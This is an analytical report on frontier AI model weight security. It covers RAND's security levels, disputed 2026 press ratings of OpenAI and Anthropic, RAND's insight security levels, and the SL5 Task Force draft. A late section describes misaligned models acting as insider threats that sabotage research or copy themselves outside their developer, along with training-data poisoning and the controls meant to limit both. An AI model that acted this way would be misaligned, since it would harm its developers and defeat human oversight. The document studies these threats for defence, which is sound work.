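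Part of this dispute depends on the chance that any one person will leak the weights, which nobody knows. Suppose a company wants to keep the total risk from its staff below 10 per cent. If the risks are independent, it can accept a risk of about 0.5 per cent per person with 20 people, but only about 0.1 per cent with 100. A background check probably couldn't distinguish between those two levels of risk.

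RAND's interfaces limit what each person could take, so a reviewer who counts the people on an access list should also ask what each of them can do. Nearly all the experts agreed on the value of modern, well-built basic infrastructure, and many stressed it independently, because it lets a security team see and control its own network and makes the other measures work better. A reviewer with little time could start by checking this infrastructure.

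Breaches at other organisations give reason to doubt that demanding security measures guarantee the result. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among those that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. There may be a more recent example. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to break into several government agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Reuters summarised the report but could not verify it (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published in The Jerusalem Post).

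The case matters because SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for highly classified material. If hackers broke into a network with that protection, the requirement is not enough by itself. But such cases can't show how often the protection fails, since agencies rarely publish the attacks they stopped.

### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On the same day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to Reuters, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this report either, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

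Anthropic's reply is the best clue to who did the reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The article gives no such reply from OpenAI. The wording in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site ynet, could suggest that the reviewers had worked inside the two companies. Anthropic's statement is more specific, though the company has an interest in casting doubt on the result.

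Reviewers without internal access can more reliably conclude that a company is below level 3 than that it is at level 3. An admitted gap or a leaked document can show that a measure is missing, but confirming that all 106 measures are in place requires inspection from inside the company. An outside review can therefore put an upper limit on a company's level, but it can't rule out that the actual level is much lower.

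Anthropic's own statements also suggest an upper limit on its level. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with a senior researcher's access. If Anthropic counts such a person as sophisticated, it has in effect said that it doesn't meet the goal of SL3. If it means only insiders with a state's help, its statement is compatible with SL3 but not with SL4.

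Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state like China. "Fully" fits the benchmark reading, in which a company can have most of the listed measures in place, while the remark about China concerns the goal. Inferring the second claim from the first requires rejecting the view of the experts who thought SL3 was enough against everyone. Rosen evidently rejects it, and Anthropic's admission about state attackers supports her.

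The warning about states therefore doesn't depend much on the unpublished reviews. No developer could have met the whole SL4 list in 2024, so a reviewer could have concluded that both companies were below SL4 without examining either. The lack of graphics processors that withstand physical attacks remains an obstacle. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, similarly describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and not designed to stop states.

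The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 is harder to interpret. RAND's framework has no fractional levels, so a company just below SL3 is strictly at SL2, whose definition leaves out insiders and syndicates. On the benchmark reading, such a company could be missing one measure or ten. The wording also changed as other outlets repeated the story. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) writes "at or below Level 3" in the text, but the summary above it places both companies below that level.

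It is also unclear what received the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the level applies to the two companies, while the warning about hackers concerns their AI systems. RAND rates the system that holds the weights, and a company may have several such systems. Suppose it serves customers from a data centre at SL3 but trains the same model on machines at SL2. A thief could take the weights during training, so SL2 is the level that matters for that model.

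A breach of one of a developer's systems doesn't by itself mean the weights are below SL3, because the weights may be on a separate system. For example, *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. That breach would be more serious if the messages contained passwords or explained how to reach the weights.

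The next table sets out what a reader would need in order to interpret the December ratings.

| What the reader needs to know | What the press accounts contain |
|---|---|
| Who did the review | RAND, according to Anthropic |
| What the reviewers could see | Nothing inside Anthropic's systems, according to Anthropic; no information for OpenAI |
| Whether the level refers to the goal or the benchmark | No information |
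| Which systems and models the reviewers rated | The two companies as a whole |
| When the reviewers gathered their evidence | No information |
| Which measures were missing, or which attacks would succeed | No information |

To decide what to do next, a company mostly needs to know which measures it is missing. A company that only has to shorten its deadlines for software updates could reach SL3 within weeks, but one whose researchers can still read the weights directly has to rebuild the tools they work with. According to Mehta, Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, and that this could slow model development. Those steps resemble the costly measures that divided RAND's experts.

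Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and that someone should require them to. RAND thanks Neuberger and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, for contributing to its 2024 report. A dispute over the ratings is therefore partly between people who helped with the scale, and they could probably agree on what a proper review should examine.

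OpenAI has already accepted outside reviewers on its premises for other purposes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A review of weight security on similar terms could count the accounts with access to the weights, test the interfaces and search for forgotten copies.

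Publishing all the findings of a security review would show attackers which gaps to exploit. A company could instead publish the level, the systems it covers, the date of the review and the access the reviewers had, and say whether they checked the security measures or tried to steal the weights. It could give the list of gaps to a government agency in confidence and publish it once the gaps are closed.

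## How later reports changed and extended the framework

RAND's 2024 levels rate the system that holds a model's weights. A developer could reach SL3 and still have its training techniques stolen or its training data sabotaged. Two documents from 2026 deal with these gaps. In March, Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of a standard for RAND's top level. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND applied the framework to research secrets, which they call algorithmic insights.

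### Separate levels for research secrets

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper, whether in training a model, improving it afterwards or running it for customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of a developer's improvements could match its results with an eighth of the computing power otherwise needed. The real gain would be smaller, because developers publish some of their improvements. But a stolen technique stays useful longer than stolen weights, which soon fall behind, because a thief can apply the technique to every later model.

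The new scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the attacker categories OC1 to OC5. To avoid confusion, RAND now calls the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". Each insight level includes the measures for weights at the same level. The overview tables list 4 additional measures at ISL1, 18 at ISL2, 37 at ISL3, 39 at ISL4 and 10 at ISL5.

A company can therefore protect its weights better than its research secrets, but the scale doesn't allow the reverse, because ISL4 also requires the measures of WSL4. The practical reason is that someone who can read the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them.

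### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Several of RAND's main protections for weights depend on the weights file being large. The developer caps how much data can leave, and researchers can work freely in an isolated room because nobody can memorise terabytes. Neither measure protects a technique that someone can explain in half an hour. If speech conveys at most 100 bits a second, the limit RAND assumed in 2024 for reading, a 30-minute call transmits at most about 22 KB. The SL5 cap of 50 GB a month would allow more than two million such calls. A cap low enough to block one call would also stop researchers from reading their own results.

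RAND's rule that weights stay on servers and never on laptops does not work for research insights, because researchers can use a model without reading its weights but have to understand a technique to work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

Surveillance is also more useful when the secret is small. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated with the sound. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, hired hackers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of which took less than 15 minutes. Either method could reveal how a developer trained a frontier model, though neither would obtain the model's weights.

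The new list of attack vectors reflects this change. It has 44 vectors in the same nine categories, and RAND describes 38 as inherited and six as new.

| Category | Vectors in 2024 | Vectors in 2026 | Marked as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | 0 |
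| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** | **6** |

The four categories of ordinary digital security shrank from 15 vectors to 10, so the 38 inherited vectors can't all be the same as the 38 from 2024. The use of zero-days at scale, for example, no longer has its own entry. RAND probably merged some old vectors and split others, so the increase from 38 to 44 is a poor measure of how much harder insights are to protect.

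Together, the categories for human intelligence, physical access and nontrivial access to data grew from 15 vectors to 25. The new entries include spying from outside a building, reading over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation. They also include former employees, who still remember what they learned after the company closes their accounts.

### Compartments instead of caps

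Since size no longer helps, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing secrets into groups and giving people only the groups their work requires. In their example, one team at an imaginary company has developed a secret training recipe. A researcher on another team, which selects training data, needs to know how the recipe responds to different data.

| Level | How the researcher gets an answer | What a thief gains by taking over the researcher's account |
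|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Opens the full recipe, as any employee can | Secrets from every team |
| ISL2 | Asks a manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary | The researcher's own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | Receives a summary that omits the techniques, through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert | Much the same, but requests to several compartments look suspicious |
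| ISL4 | Receives a summary that two people have approved and that carries a unique marker | Much the same, but the company can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | Receives a reviewed summary on a drive that staff hand over in person, without learning who works on the recipe | Only material from the researcher's own compartment |

The system of compartments works well against an attacker who wants everything the company knows. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so full control of one compartment's servers does not give an attacker access to the others. At ISL5, an intelligence service would need a separate operation for each compartment.

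Compartments help much less if the attacker wants only the recipe, because any one of the people who developed it could explain it to an outsider. In RAND's example, the recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, so losing that compartment alone would be a disaster. RAND notes that an insight's value does not seem to depend on how easy it is to defend. For example, the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, was very valuable but simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

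ISL5 would also place a heavy burden on AI companies and their staff. People in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Nobody may work on the secrets remotely, and staff might have to live on site. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force argued that the extreme compartmentalisation used in US government programmes would make AI companies too unproductive, and doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. ISL5 also restricts some insights to people cleared by a single country, which would be difficult for companies with many foreign researchers.

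RAND's experts mostly accepted the need for strong security and its cost, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified that cost for a particular company. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielding against side channels were necessary or good value, while most experts from the intelligence world considered them essential.

### The same attackers, with different evidence

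Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's 2024 definitions of the attacker levels, OC1 to OC5, unchanged. Their main workshop took place in May 2025, almost a year before the tests in which AI agents outperformed novice hackers. The report warns about AI tools that leak secrets inside a company, but it does not adjust the attacker levels to account for cheaper attacks.

The evidence behind the new levels is also thinner. Twenty experts took part, compared with 32 in 2024, and RAND lists only one under AI research. According to the method description, each expert gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether an attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. In 2024, a score of 4 meant a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. In the new study, a 4 may mean only that most experts thought the attack feasible. Readers can't check this because the appendix that the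 report cites for the full scores doesn't contain any.

### Who wrote the SL5 draft and why it starts early

The SL5 Task Force was founded in March 2025. It is part of a US nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and both are among the draft's six authors. About 100 technical specialists contributed, including engineers from frontier AI companies and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but state that being named does not imply endorsement.

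Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, rather than to operate at it today. Developers would need to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to build a shielded facility or design a new chip, so the first version concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare. Chips are the clearest example, because manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a design for production, and a developer that asks for them later must wait for another generation.

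The draft's main use case is a developer that has almost automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that AI would probably reach this point before SL5 was available. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, which supports that warning because the target date is still more than a year away. However, Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend only SL4 for models that automate research.

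IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, recommends a different order, with a standard that begins with current best practice and later advances to protection against sophisticated states. This would give developers a target they could meet sooner. But if they waited for the later phases before ordering buildings and chips, these could arrive too late.

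### From a benchmark to control specifications

The draft is an *overlay* on the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires entrances with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the locations as "All Red Zone entry and exit points", a Red Zone being a hardened area where staff may handle protected information. They add instructions of this kind to 43 controls.

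This makes parts of the draft much more exact than RAND's benchmark. For example, the racks that hold the most sensitive machines must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. But a company that implemented all 43 controls would still not reach SL5, because the Task Force has not yet added most of the ordinary controls for highly secure systems.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards do not adequately cover checkpoints. Developers save these portable copies of a model during training so they can recover from a failure, but a thief could steal them.

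The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker but changes much of what surrounds it.

| | RAND's SL5 benchmark | The Task Force's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Model weights | Weights, research, software, inputs and outputs |
| What it should prevent | Theft | Theft, tampering and disruption |
| Where the weights are | An isolated network or a sealed device | Enclaves inside an isolated network |
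| Access for the public | Through the sealed device, once someone builds it | None |
| Limit on outgoing data | 50 GB a month from the isolated network | A hardware limit for each enclave, with no figure yet |

### Sabotage and misaligned models

The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, and Thiergart explained why in *Security*. A state whose models match a rival's has less reason to steal the rival's weights but may have more reason to damage them. If models were doing much of the AI research, even a short interruption could put a developer permanently behind. Thiergart conceded that nobody knows whether the interruption would have to last days, weeks or months.

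An attacker could sabotage a model by planting harmful examples in the data a developer collects. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require developers to keep all outside data in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and to have people review what the screening flags. They admit that current methods can't reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. RAND said in 2024 that it had avoided measures whose feasibility was unknown, but Thiergart and colleagues require one in their draft and tell developers to fund the missing research.

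Protecting against disruption can also conflict with secrecy. The draft requires traffic between SL5 sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose it. But if either device shuts down as a precaution, the link goes down too, and the draft does not settle how to provide a backup.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself outside the company. The draft contains no measures specifically for this threat and relies on defences against states that also apply to it. Limiting outgoing data would hinder a model as much as a spy, but background checks on staff would not. RAND's attacker scale does not suit this threat either, because a model working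 inside the company has no budget and may have more access than any senior researcher. RAND's 2025 workshop analysis included a code for models that steal data on their own, but none of the 44 attack vectors covers this.

### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The draft divides the isolated network into two parts. Weight enclaves hold the protected models and the machines that train or run them. The rest of the network holds other research systems and can extend to offices in a city such as San Francisco, so researchers don't have to live beside the data centre.

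Only tested and signed code may run within an enclave. Researchers can't write a few lines of code and try them directly on the weights, although they could in the isolated room that RAND describes for SL3. This will seriously hinder anyone who studies how models work internally. Experiments designed by the models themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments where they can do less damage.

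Like RAND's caps, the limit on data leaving an enclave relies on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say developers will need other controls if it doesn't hold. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models could carry out.

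Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer over the limit must be made on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates throughout training. The draft mentions daily deliveries of drives as a speculative alternative. One of its three main open questions is whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough against the most capable states.

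The other two concern detecting harmful data and vetting staff. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and only people cleared for the highest may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Companies can't use the records available to government investigators, so even screening for this clearance may not detect a foreign agent. Under the draft, SenL-5 staff are also rescreened only every 13 months, compared with every six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Intensive monitoring between screenings may make up for this, but the Task Force is unsure how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California.

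It is also unresolved who should approve the buildings. The draft assigns this to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and the Task Force asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The Task Force also does not know whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

### What depended on the weights

RAND's attacker categories were easy to reuse because they describe the resources behind an operation, not its target. For example, a thousand specialists with $1 billion threaten a training recipe as much as a file of weights. But the reuse is only weak evidence that the categories are right, because Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley helped write both RAND reports, and the second was meant to extend the framework rather than compare it with alternatives. The Task Force also took its name and its attacker category from RAND.

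The cumulative levels also worked for research secrets, and the experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. The Task Force deals only with the top level, so it has not tested the cumulative design. Its plan also makes the levels less sequential, because a developer would start on the buildings and chips for SL5 while its everyday security might still be around SL3.

The output limits, the restricted interfaces and the rule against copies on laptops were specific to weights. The Task Force can keep similar measures because it still protects weights, but they do little for the research secrets it has added. Protecting those secrets depends mainly on the isolated network, the secure rooms and the vetting of staff. None of the draft's 43 controls divides research knowledge among employees, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require formal compartments from ISL3 upwards. A developer could therefore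 follow the whole draft and still fall short of ISL3 unless it also created compartments.
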